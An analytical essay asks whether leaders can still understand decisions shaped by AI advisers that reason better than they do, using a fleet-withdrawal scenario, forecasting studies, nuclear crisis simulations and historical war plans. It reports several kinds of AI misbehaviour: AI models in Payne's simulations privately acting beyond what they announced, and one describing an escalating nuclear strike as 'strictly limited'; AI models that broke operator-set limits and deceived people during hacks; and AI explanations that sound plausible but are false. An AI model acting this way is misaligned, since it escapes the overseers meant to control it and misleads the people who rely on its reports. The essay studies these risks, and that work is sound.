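# Can humans keep strategic understanding of decisions shaped by AI that reasons better than they do?

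## What does it mean to understand a decision that a machine helped to make?

Strategic understanding means knowing what a course of action is for, what it assumes, what evidence would justify reversing it, and how to stop or change it. Heads of government, military commanders and bank executives have always needed it, because they are responsible for plans that take months or years and rarely go as expected. Much of the analysis behind their decisions now comes from artificial intelligence (AI). If AI comes to reason better than the people it advises, those people could keep all their formal power to decide but no longer understand why a course is right or when to abandon it. Researchers and officers disagree about whether this is inevitable, and some doubt it would matter much as long as the advice was good.

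### Software that advises

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends or ranks actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on military uses, describes an example. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts to produce a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, and the system suggests a weapon that is already within reach but has a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. A person authorises the strike,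 but the system determined which targets were on the list and how they were ranked.

This is different from an autonomous weapon. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the difference between the two is who picks the target. The sophistication of the software has little to do with it. Under the directive, a very capable system that finds a target, ranks it first, recommends a strike and then waits for an operator to click is not an autonomous weapon.

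Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover decision-support systems and call this a critical gap. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) read the same directive as requiring human involvement whenever forces use AI in operations. The directive's definitions favour the narrower reading because what they define is weapons.

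Armed forces are eager for these systems. The Army War College article *From Reliability to Fit* discusses the US military's Next Generation Command and Control, which combines data from formerly separate systems into one continuous picture for planners. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. Respondents put decision support among AI's largest military opportunities, but ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk. The sample is small and the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, chose whom to target, but the respondents are the sort of people who would use these systems.

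Early evidence of what AI can do came from games. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match that included a move Go masters first took for a mistake, as Hill and Blair (2025) recall in *Alien Oracles*. Unlike a naval crisis, games have fixed rules and a clear score. In July and August 2026, however, several incidents came to light in which leading AI models broke through the limits their operators had set and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that AI can now carry out a hack from start to finish on its own and deceive people along the way. Militaries have also used decision-support systems in war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite US operations in Iran, and reports that Anthropic's model Claude runs inside Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. None of this evidence measures strategic judgement directly, but it is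 reason to plan now for AI advice that is better than the minister's own judgement, and perhaps the admirals' too.

### Four tests and a fleet

Suppose a country keeps a fleet in a strait that its neighbour also claims, and the neighbour has begun to mass missiles and landing craft on the far shore. Ordinary doctrine is to stay, because the ships deter a landing and leaving would look like giving up the claim. The defence minister's decision-support system recommends withdrawing the whole fleet. Its analysis runs to 3,000 pages and the minister has twelve hours to answer, which allows about fourteen seconds a page. Ten staff officers could split the pages and read them properly, but each would know only a tenth of the argument.

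What would the minister have to grasp in order to understand this recommendation? As a working definition, a decision-maker has strategic understanding who can

1. state the aim, and what the plan trades away for it;
2. name the premises that carry the recommendation;
3. say what evidence would reverse it;
4. say how and when to change course.

No academic field uses exactly this list, but professional government advisers arrived at most of it long ago. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets rules for US intelligence agencies in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under these rules, analysts should state openly any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument, explain what follows if it proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would alter their judgement.

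Military planners have a similar habit. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar looks for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to events. His everyday example is a dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, so a forecast of evening rain is a "signpost" that the assumption is failing. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a "hedging action". In 1987, Dewar's team found that a proposed US military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the US would keep its lead in long-range weapons. Once this assumption was made explicit, the planners changed the doctrine to address it.

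In the strait example, the system might recommend withdrawing tonight either to avoid a war this month or to keep the strait open to shipping for ten years. These aims would require different actions within a week if the neighbour started boarding merchant ships. A minister who does not know which aim the plan is meant to serve cannot tell whether it is working. The plan also sacrifices something, perhaps the confidence of an ally across the water, and the minister should be able to say why the aim justifies that loss.

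Suppose next that the advice in the 3,000 pages depends on two claims. The first is that the neighbour's new missiles could sink the fleet at anchor, and the second is that its leaders take the fleet for the start of a blockade and will strike to prevent one. Much else in the analysis could be wrong without harm. But if the neighbour's leaders think the fleet is a bluff, withdrawing it invites the landing it was there to stop. An intercepted message calling the fleet a bluff would therefore reverse the advice, and the minister needs to know that before signing so that someone can look for such a message.

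Reversing a decision takes time. Suppose the fleet needs four days to sail back, but several weeks if the neighbour has mined the channel in the meantime. The minister would then want to know which sightings of minelayers should trigger a return, and might leave minesweepers in a nearby port in case the channel is mined.

The minister could cheat by reading all four answers off a one-page summary, which the system could produce in seconds, so the tests are worth little unless they test an ability. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2015) treats understanding as a kind of control over reasons. In her example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), somebody can accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. On Hills's view, a person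 who understands the connection can follow an explanation of it, give one, and draw further conclusions from it. Other philosophers with similar views point to car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before.

The test of the minister's understanding is a question the summary does not answer, such as whether withdrawal still follows if the neighbour pulls back half its landing craft at hour nine, or if an ally offers to put its own ships in the strait. A minister who understands the advice can at least begin to work this out from the two claims about missiles and the blockade, while one who has memorised the page has to go back to the system. The minister's confidence is a poor guide to which of these is the case. Psychologists such as Frank Keil have found that people commonly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, and that they are often badly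 wrong.

Not everyone accepts an account of understanding built on explaining. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's set of abilities is too narrow, at least for morality, where first-hand experience matters too. Stephen Grimm allows that a person may understand something without being able to put it into words. On either view, an old commander who senses that a position is bad but cannot say why may well understand something, despite failing all four tests. But a minister has to defend the decision to a cabinet and perhaps hand it to a successor, and an unspoken sense of the situation is not enough for either task. It therefore seems right to expect people who hold office to be able to state their reasons, even if that demand is too strict as a general theory of understanding.

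### Software, authority and being right

Knowing how the software works is different from understanding its advice, and can't replace it. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes what a person understands from what represents it. A driver can learn from a fuel gauge how much petrol is left without knowing anything about the gauge. Similarly, a minister could take a course on neural networks and learn nothing about the strait. But the comparison holds only while the gauge works, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways a military system might fail, including corrupted training data and false sensor readings planted by an enemy. Knowing what evidence would reverse the advice therefore includes knowing some things about the software. The minister should know, for example, if half the case for withdrawal rests on one radar feed and the neighbour has faked radar signals before.

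Legal authority is easier to keep than understanding. Annett and Giordano describe how an operator can slide from making decisions to supervising them, keeping the same authority while the system partly settles the decision in advance by ranking and framing the information. The fleet system may have compared withdrawing, staying and sending reinforcements but never listed replacing the warships with coastguard vessels, and the minister's signature would still be legally sufficient.

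People can also understand a plan without having authority over it. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant proposed to take Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, by leaving his supply lines behind and attacking from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman saw exactly where the plan might fail and expected defeat, but did his part because Grant ordered it. Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair use the story as a model for trusting AI advice that looks mad to a competent general. But Sherman would have done fairly well on the four tests, because he knew the plan's aim and which of its premises worried him. He understood the plan even though he disagreed with it and turned out to be wrong.

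*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) starts from the point that having a correct explanation is not enough for understanding, because one must also grasp it. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a person learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person now knows the cause but would still ask how it works. Herodotus tells of Croesus, king of Lydia, who asked the oracles whether to attack Persia and heard that a great empire would fall if he did. The answer was correct, but Croesus did not understand that it meant his own empire.

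Even a clear, correct answer can go out of date. Withdrawal may be right on Monday and wrong by Thursday, so a minister who knows only that it was right on Monday has to ask the system again every day. That works if the system is always available and always right, which is why some people think a proven record is all a leader needs. They may be right about what leaders need, but the minister is relying on the system and could not say on Thursday what had changed.

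### What leaders already take on trust

A minister can understand a decision without knowing everything an admiral knows. Leaders have always acted on advice from engineers, economists, spies and generals whose work they could not have done themselves. If that ruled out understanding, nobody would ever have understood a large decision. The harder question is how much understanding an ordinary briefing conveys.

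Philosophers disagree about whether people can pass on understanding by telling. Myles Burnyeat held that you can pass on knowledge by saying "the next train is at 4:15", but that you don't pass on understanding just by expressing it. Hills agrees, arguing that understanding is an ability and that people cannot pass on abilities just by talking. Grimm replies with an everyday example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You arrive late, I ask why, you say "traffic", and I understand at once because I already know about roads and cars.

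A good military briefing works on the same principle. A minister who has never commanded a ship can understand "Their missiles now outrange ours." If the minister needs to know more, the admiral can often explain it, because the two share most of their picture of the world. If the admiral's answers seem thin, the minister can ask other admirals, a rival service or an ally's naval staff, some of whom would be eager to find a flaw in the argument. The rules on stating assumptions and naming indicators make this easier because they require the expert to share the parts of the reasoning that a non-expert can use.

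So the minister has always relied partly on other people's understanding. It would be new for a minister to receive advice whose reasoning no person follows, whether because of its complexity, its speed or the limits of human ability. Large plans have long been too much for one person to understand, but a minister could still question forty officers about the parts each of them understood. In the strait, the officers may not be able to help in this way. They know that doctrine is to stay, and they have found no error in the pages they have had time to read, but none of them understands why the system recommends leaving.

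## Why might advanced AI give advice that leaders cannot check?

By 1960 a checkers program could learn, in 10 to 20 hours of play, to beat the person who had written it. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took this as a warning about war. He rejected the view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He granted that people could probably work out eventually how any machine of theirs behaves, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, too late for criticism to change anything. This could happen even if the machine were no cleverer than its operators, as long as it was faster. Wiener compared the problem to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

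Wiener also worried that such a machine might pursue the wrong goal. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because there have been too few nuclear wars to use instead. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could produce a policy that wins "on points" but leads to the nation's destruction. His peacetime example is a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

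Hill, a management scholar at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, update the argument with three claims. First, advanced AI will have better strategic judgement than commanders, because it can find faint patterns in huge datasets and explore strategies by playing against itself, without being limited by human habits. Second, the more creative its advice is, the harder commanders will find it to understand at first. Third, explanations won't help them understand it in time, because nobody can verify an explanation in the middle of a battle, and the AI can easily produce one that is plausible, comforting and false. They compare giving such an explanation to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents.

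Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, had raised a similar possibility in 2018 in The Atlantic's *How the Enlightenment Ends*. One of his three concerns was that AI might reach the goals people set for it but be unable to explain why its actions were best, because its decisions had surpassed "the explanatory powers of human language and reason". He put this as a question and admitted that he lacked technical competence. His concern extended beyond military command to society as a whole, which he feared could lose the ability to interpret its own world. He noted that Go players had used the game to learn ways of thinking they could apply elsewhere in life, while the program that beat them had no purpose except winning. Language models now give fluent explanations, so the more pressing question is whether those explanations are true.

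Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will judge strategy better than the people it advises.
2. Much of its best advice will be advice that human experts can't follow unaided.
3. Its explanations won't make up the difference before the leader has to decide.
4. Leaders will have no other way to check the advice in time.
5. Rivalry will push them to act on it anyway.

Hill and Blair would object to the fourth premise, because they want independently built AI systems to check one another. The other four premises are close to what they believe.

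### Premise 1: better judgement

Nobody has measured strategic judgement directly, because nobody can fight the same war twice with different advisers. The closest evidence comes from forecasting, which is one part of strategy.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could predict which new business ventures would succeed. They used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers collected every prediction before fundraising closed, so no model could have already seen the results. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which of two projects would raise more, for every pair in both orders, a total of 870 comparisons. Together,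 346 managers covered the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on paper while being filmed.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67 percent for the best investor and 56 percent for the managers' combined ranking. Guessing would get 50 percent. With only 30 projects, the model's lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although its lead over the managers is clear. The managers were much better at spotting the few big successes than at ordering pairs. Their top five picks raised 85 percent as much as the true top five, about level with the good models and well ahead of the best investor's 50 percent. Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's produced a worse forecast than the model's alone, so adding a human opinion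 does not always help.

But a Kickstarter project doesn't react when someone bets against it, as a military rival might. Csaszar and colleagues say that their test left out competitors who react, and they call it a "fruit fly" setting, convenient to study and much simpler than most strategy. They also describe critics who think strategy depends on two things the tournament hardly tested: inventing new theories of how a situation works, and knowledge that people pick up through practice and can't write down.

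AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were compared with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute had listed the same problem among its caveats.

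*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots in a forecasting contest by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals did beat every individual bot. But most ministers don't have superforecasters on staff, so a system that matches the best humans may already forecast better than they or their advisers can.

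Deciding how to respond to an opponent takes much more than forecasting what the opponent will do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, publicly announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Some of the play was skilled. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, won all its open-ended games. While the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced.

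Claude won only a third of the games that had a deadline. GPT-5.2 had lost every open-ended game by being passive, but it won three-quarters of its deadline games. In one, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12, treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, and lost to a sudden nuclear escalation. The deadline games used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone explains the reversal.

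The menu also included eight ways of giving ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 percent of games for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. Every game produced a clear winner, although most people would not say that a nuclear war has one, and the results resemble Wiener's victory on points. Since the models only played each other, the games can't show whether any of them would beat a competent human. The models were skilled at reading opponents but also showed some very poor judgement, and a leader would need to know which of the two was behind a given piece of advice.

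In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026), who used to run US counterintelligence policy, argues that no AI could be an oracle in strategy. His first reason is that enemies often hide the facts that matter most, and AI is making it easier to plant false ones. Past records can also mislead. Before the Cuban missile crisis, American U-2 spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had put no offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like it. Brenner thinks a system trained on history would lean towards the same mistake. Even with perfect data, he adds, the future isn't fixed, because governments react to each other's moves.

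The premise requires only that AI advise leaders better than humans do. It doesn't require an oracle, and Brenner is right that there will be none. The analysts who got Cuba wrong were human, and Brenner himself cites the Israeli intelligence chief who was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal and the American officers who refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor. A system that made such mistakes somewhat less often would satisfy the premise.

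His objection is stronger when the leader knows something the system doesn't. If the neighbour's president told the minister over dinner last month that he would never fire first, that conversation might outweigh much of the 3,000 pages, and perhaps nobody entered it into the system. The minister could then have good reason to overrule the system, even if it is the better analyst.

### Premise 2: stranger advice

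Hill and Blair claim that creativity makes AI harder to understand, and they support this with examples from games: AlphaGo's move 37, and AlphaStar, a program that mastered the strategy game StarCraft II with play that top humans found "unimaginably unusual". They don't measure the trade-off. People remember move 37 because it was both odd and brilliant. Showing that the trade-off exists would also require counting the odd moves that were bad and the strong moves that any professional would have played. A fair test might have one group of experts rate a large batch of AI-written plans for quality and novelty, and time how long another group needs to understand each plan with help.

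The claim is partly true by definition, since a plan that experts understood at once would hardly be surprising. The minister needs to know whether experts would still be baffled after someone explained the plan. Hill and Blair's own essay offers a counterexample in Sherman, who understood Grant's plan for Vicksburg but expected it to fail.

The game examples may also be a poor guide to the systems that ministers are likely to use. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Language models learned from human writing, and so far their strategic reasoning reads much like ours. In Payne's simulations, the models wrote about credibility, reputation and bluffing in terms familiar to any student of the Cold War. This might change if developers rely more on trial and error and less on human text. For now, the claim that the best advice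 will be the strangest is a reasonable guess about future systems, but there is little evidence for it from present ones.

### Premise 3: explanations that fail

Csaszar and colleagues think AI may be easier to question than people. Each model in their tournament wrote an analysis before choosing, and an organisation can inspect and debate that text, but not an executive's gut feeling. Hill and Blair reply that the text may have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

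An argument with valid reasoning and true premises is a good one, whatever produced it. In mathematics, a reader needs to check nothing else. Strategic arguments are usually less conclusive because they weigh many uncertain things against each other, and a minister uses the stated reasons to decide what to watch for.

Suppose an AI system advises a minister to withdraw a fleet. Its summary cites the range of a neighbour's missiles, but the recommendation depends on the situation's resemblance to several hundred past crises. When the neighbour pulls the missiles back, the minister concludes that the danger has passed and keeps the fleet in place, although the system would still recommend withdrawal if asked again. A false explanation can therefore do damage even when the advice is right, because it leads the minister to watch the wrong warning signs.

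An explanation can also mislead by its tone. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose an option called "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. A random accident built into the simulation then escalated the campaign to all-out nuclear war. The description was accurate about the intended targets, but a tired reader might have taken it for a moderate proposal.

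With present systems, leaders would find it harder to know whether to believe an AI's reasoning than to read it all. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 21 games, three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. That is about 37,000 words a game, which one officer could read in an afternoon. The fleet system's 3,000 pages would take much longer, and a real war might produce far more than that.

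### Premise 4: no other way to check

People can often check an answer they could never have found. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct. A mathematician can verify someone else's proof line by line, and so can a computer if the proof is written in a formal language. Programmers can run new code on test cases and see within minutes whether it works. If leaders could check strategic advice as easily, they could rely on AI systems much cleverer than themselves with little risk.

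Some of the advice is easier to check than to produce. In the strait, engineers and intelligence officers can look into whether the neighbour's missiles could sink the fleet, and they might get a decent answer within hours. But checking the system's answer on whether the neighbour's leaders expect a blockade is hardly easier than working it out, because it depends on what a handful of people believe, and they have every reason to hide it. Confirming every sentence in the 3,000 pages also wouldn't reveal a good option that the system never considered.

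Strategic advice is even harder to check because its results can take years to appear. Csaszar and colleagues contrast strategy with chess and protein folding, where the goal is fixed and researchers can verify a solution against an independent standard. Nobody can do this for a strategic decision until long after making it. A plan to keep the strait open for ten years may take ten years to fail, and even then the minister never sees what would have happened otherwise. If the fleet leaves and no war follows, the minister cannot tell from the historical record whether leaving prevented a war or none was coming.

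Opponents also adapt, unlike bridges and computer programs. Wiener pointed out that Nelson beat continental navies partly by judging their inexperience from their record, and that Napoleon profited from knowing how rigid the Austrian general Wurmser was. A clever opponent can exploit being judged by its record. GPT-5.2 launched its "strictly limited" strike on turn 19, after 18 turns in which it had built up a pattern of threatening more than it carried out. Its opponent, Gemini, cited that pattern and predicted a conventional attack. That forecast would have looked sensible to a human who checked it against GPT-5.2's earlier behavior.

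Advice is also hard to check when experts disagree about what counts as success. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight leading models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models. The benchmark didn't mark any answer as correct or include human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree starkly. They disagree partly about facts and partly about how much risk of war is worth accepting to keep an ally's confidence. Analysis can't settle that second question for a leader.

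One easy way to check advice without understanding it is to ask the system again. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times. On the crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. These were short multiple-choice questions, and the researchers used a setting that allows random variation, so a carefully built system might be more consistent.

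If an AI system gives different answers to the same question, leaders learn that its advice may be unreliable, but they learn much less from consistent answers. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on the crisis questions, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, although in under 2 percent of its answers.

Leaders can check much of a plan, particularly its claims about equipment, distances and dates, but not the parts that depend on what other people intend or on what the country should want. In a crisis, those parts are often decisive.

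### Premise 5: pressure to act anyway

Leaders can reject advice they can't check, but Hill and Blair argue that a commander who does so risks losing to an enemy who accepts it. Suppose both sides in the strait have good systems, and the neighbour's generals act on their system's advice within the hour while the minister spends two days asking questions. If the advice is usually right, those two days put the minister's side at a disadvantage, and the minister will ask fewer questions next time. Both governments might prefer that everyone slow down, but neither can safely do so alone.

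American policy already applies this reasoning to military AI as a whole. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race and tells commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims don't quite match its users'. One of the memo's projects is to develop AI agents for decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The memo also calls for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to learn where each one goes wrong. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth included testing and evaluation among the areas where the department would be "blowing up" barriers. These policies make it harder for a commander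 to defend refusing an AI's advice, though they don't order anyone to follow it.

There is some evidence on the other side. Hill and Blair mention a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed their decisions to question the system's logic. Hill and Blair count this as a drawback, but it also suggests that leaders don't simply defer to AI, at least in an exercise with no real losses. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although such promises don't cover the analysis those humans receive.

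The pressure to skip checking the AI's advice also varies a great deal with the decision. A government has minutes to respond to a missile attack but years to plan a shipbuilding programme, so rivalry gives it very little reason to leave advice about shipbuilding unchecked.

Where the pressure is strong, it comes from leaders' beliefs about AI, whether or not they are correct. A minister convinced that a neighbouring country has a superb system will hurry even if both countries' systems are mediocre, so leaders could end up deferring to advice worse than their admirals'. Deadlines make this more dangerous. Payne's models made some of their worst misjudgements of opponents in games where time was running out, which is also when a minister would have the least chance of catching the mistake.

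## What happened when leaders relied on war plans and models they could not examine?

Leaders acted on analysis they could not check long before AI existed. An analysis is opaque if its user cannot examine its real grounds, whether because of secrecy, complexity, speed or the user's limited ability. The German mobilisation plan of 1914, the American nuclear war plan and a Soviet computer model of the 1980s were all opaque to the leaders who relied on them. In each case, other people could have examined the analysis, and some eventually did.

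### Germany, 1 August 1914

Germany's mobilisation order was two sentences long. In *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, Kaiser Wilhelm II and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg (1914) told the army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and named 2 August as the first day. Everything else was in the plans, which sent most of the army west against France and left a weak force to hold off Russia.

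Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It seemed that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to march the whole army east instead.

Moltke refused, and HistoryNet quotes him as saying that the deployment of millions "cannot be improvised" and that the Kaiser would get "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply". He said the arrangements had taken a year of work and nobody could alter them now. Barbara Tuchman's history *The Guns of August*, in a passage quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), counts 11,000 trains, running ten minutes apart.

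Moltke also made a strategic argument that the Kaiser was able to judge: France was already mobilising, so an army that marched into Russia would have the French behind it. By his own account, this did not persuade the Kaiser. The Kaiser gave way only after hearing that changing the deployment would cause chaos, a claim he was not able to judge, and being promised that strong forces could go east once the deployment was complete.

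The Kaiser did overrule Moltke on one point. He had an aide telegraph a division to stay out of Luxembourg, and when Moltke said he needed the railways there, the Kaiser told him to use others. At about eleven that night a telegram came from the British king, who knew nothing of any guarantee about France, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked. Three days later German troops marched into Belgium and Britain declared war.

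Historians still dispute whether Moltke was right that nobody could change the plan. General Hermann von Staab, who ran the army's railway division, later published a book setting out a contingency plan for such a change, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. HistoryNet says the staff had drawn up a plan for attacking in the east, which Moltke did not mention to the Kaiser. But the General Staff had scrapped its eastern deployment plan in April 1913, so any timetable in the files was sixteen months old. Staab was also writing with hindsight and had his division's reputation to defend. The army probably could have turned east, but slowly and at great risk. If so, the difficulty Moltke described was due in good part to his own staff's decision to stop keeping an eastern plan ready.

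The Kaiser could not tell whether "cannot" meant that the change was physically impossible, that it was too dangerous or that his general, Moltke, did not want it. Moltke was not neutral, since he had pressed the chancellor three days earlier to mobilise first (Moltke, 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*) and thought a war on two fronts was coming anyway. Staab's officers could have given a second opinion, but there is no sign that the Kaiser asked for one.

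*Railroads During Mobilization* says the German chancellor learned only on 1 August 1914 how little room the plan left for diplomacy. The army also had not told political leaders in advance that it would assault the fortress of Liège, which meant invading neutral Belgium. If the chancellor had read the plan in 1913, during peacetime, he could have insisted that the staff keep an eastern version up to date.

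Something similar happened in Vienna that summer. Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had to decide whether to break off the deployment against Serbia and redirect his 2nd Army. The head of his railway office told him that the railways could not cope with the change. *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg Monarchy's part in it, calls this a "plausible argument" for what Conrad knew his supreme commander wanted anyway. An expert's claim that a change is impossible is useful to leaders who would rather not change course, because nobody else in the room can test it.

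### The American nuclear war plan

In 1960 the US armed forces combined their nuclear plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The historian David Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan", after Moltke's predecessor, who had planned the advance through Belgium. If the United States had struck first with its full force, it would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. These figures come from records that the National Security Archive, a research institute, spent years getting released.

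These numbers followed from a few rules. In February 1960 President Eisenhower approved a mix of targets that included nuclear forces, centres of government and military control, and cities with their industry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, then decided how much damage each kind of target had to suffer. A censored April draft, which the Archive has partly reconstructed, seems to have required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites and a 90 percent chance of destroying half the industrial floor space in cities. Planners at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear arm, gave each aiming point enough weapons to reach the required figure.

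A small change in that figure greatly changes the number of weapons needed. Suppose each weapon has an even chance of reaching and destroying its target, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Two weapons then give a 75 percent chance of success, four give 94 percent and seven give 99 percent. In general, if each weapon succeeds with probability p, at least one of n weapons succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

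In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force and raising it to 99 percent would double it. The formula gives almost exactly these ratios for any value of p. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from Rosenberg suggesting that the planners wanted as much as 97 percent for the first 200 aiming points.

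Other rules pushed the total higher. The planners counted damage from blast but not from fire or radiation, so they assigned extra bombs to targets that would have burned down anyway. They also counted no damage from bombs that missed, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". When McNamara asked how many weapons the rules would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, he was told three of 80 kilotons each, compared with the 22-kiloton bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

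None of this takes advanced mathematics, but very few civilians could see the plan because its designers had created a special category of secrecy for it. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs had only a few weeks at the end of 1960 to review it. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, got the planners' cooperation only because he carried a letter from the president that gave him nearly the authority of the defense secretary. President Kennedy's briefing in September 1961, preserved in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), covered the plan's "salient characteristics".

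Outsiders also had trouble checking the planners' claims about their own abilities. The Air Force had won control of the planning partly because of its powerful computers. A Navy investigation found that the computers did less than 5 percent of the targeting work. The Navy was a rival and wanted a result like this, but it also had officers who knew enough to investigate the claims.

People who gained access to the plans found problems quickly. Kistiakowsky saw that the planners used the same target list whether the United States struck first or second, so a retaliatory strike might drop five weapons on a base whose bombers had already left. He also thought the damage rules created a false need for more weapons. When he reported back, Eisenhower said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

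General David Shoup, the Marine commandant, noticed on a chart that the planned attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. He asked whether the United States could leave China out if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, reportedly hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". The procedures allowed commanders to withhold some strikes, but Shoup thought the provision too weak to rely on.

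Carl Kaysen is perhaps the best example of how well an outsider could understand the war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) describes him as a Harvard economist who had been at the White House for about a month. By then he had written an analysis of the plan's targeting, assumptions and limitations. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) records that he had also designed an alternative, a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. His alternative was not reassuring, but he clearly understood the existing plan well enough to write a different one.

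Civilians who understood the plan still did not control it. Kistiakowsky himself advised putting it into effect as the best that anyone could expect for the moment, and it took effect in April 1961. McNamara was appalled, yet the first version revised under him was still massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive (2007). Later presidents tried to steer targeting through directives. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) includes two of these, Presidential Directive 59 under Carter and National Security Decision Directive 13 under Reagan. Military planners still turned the presidents' directives into aiming points.

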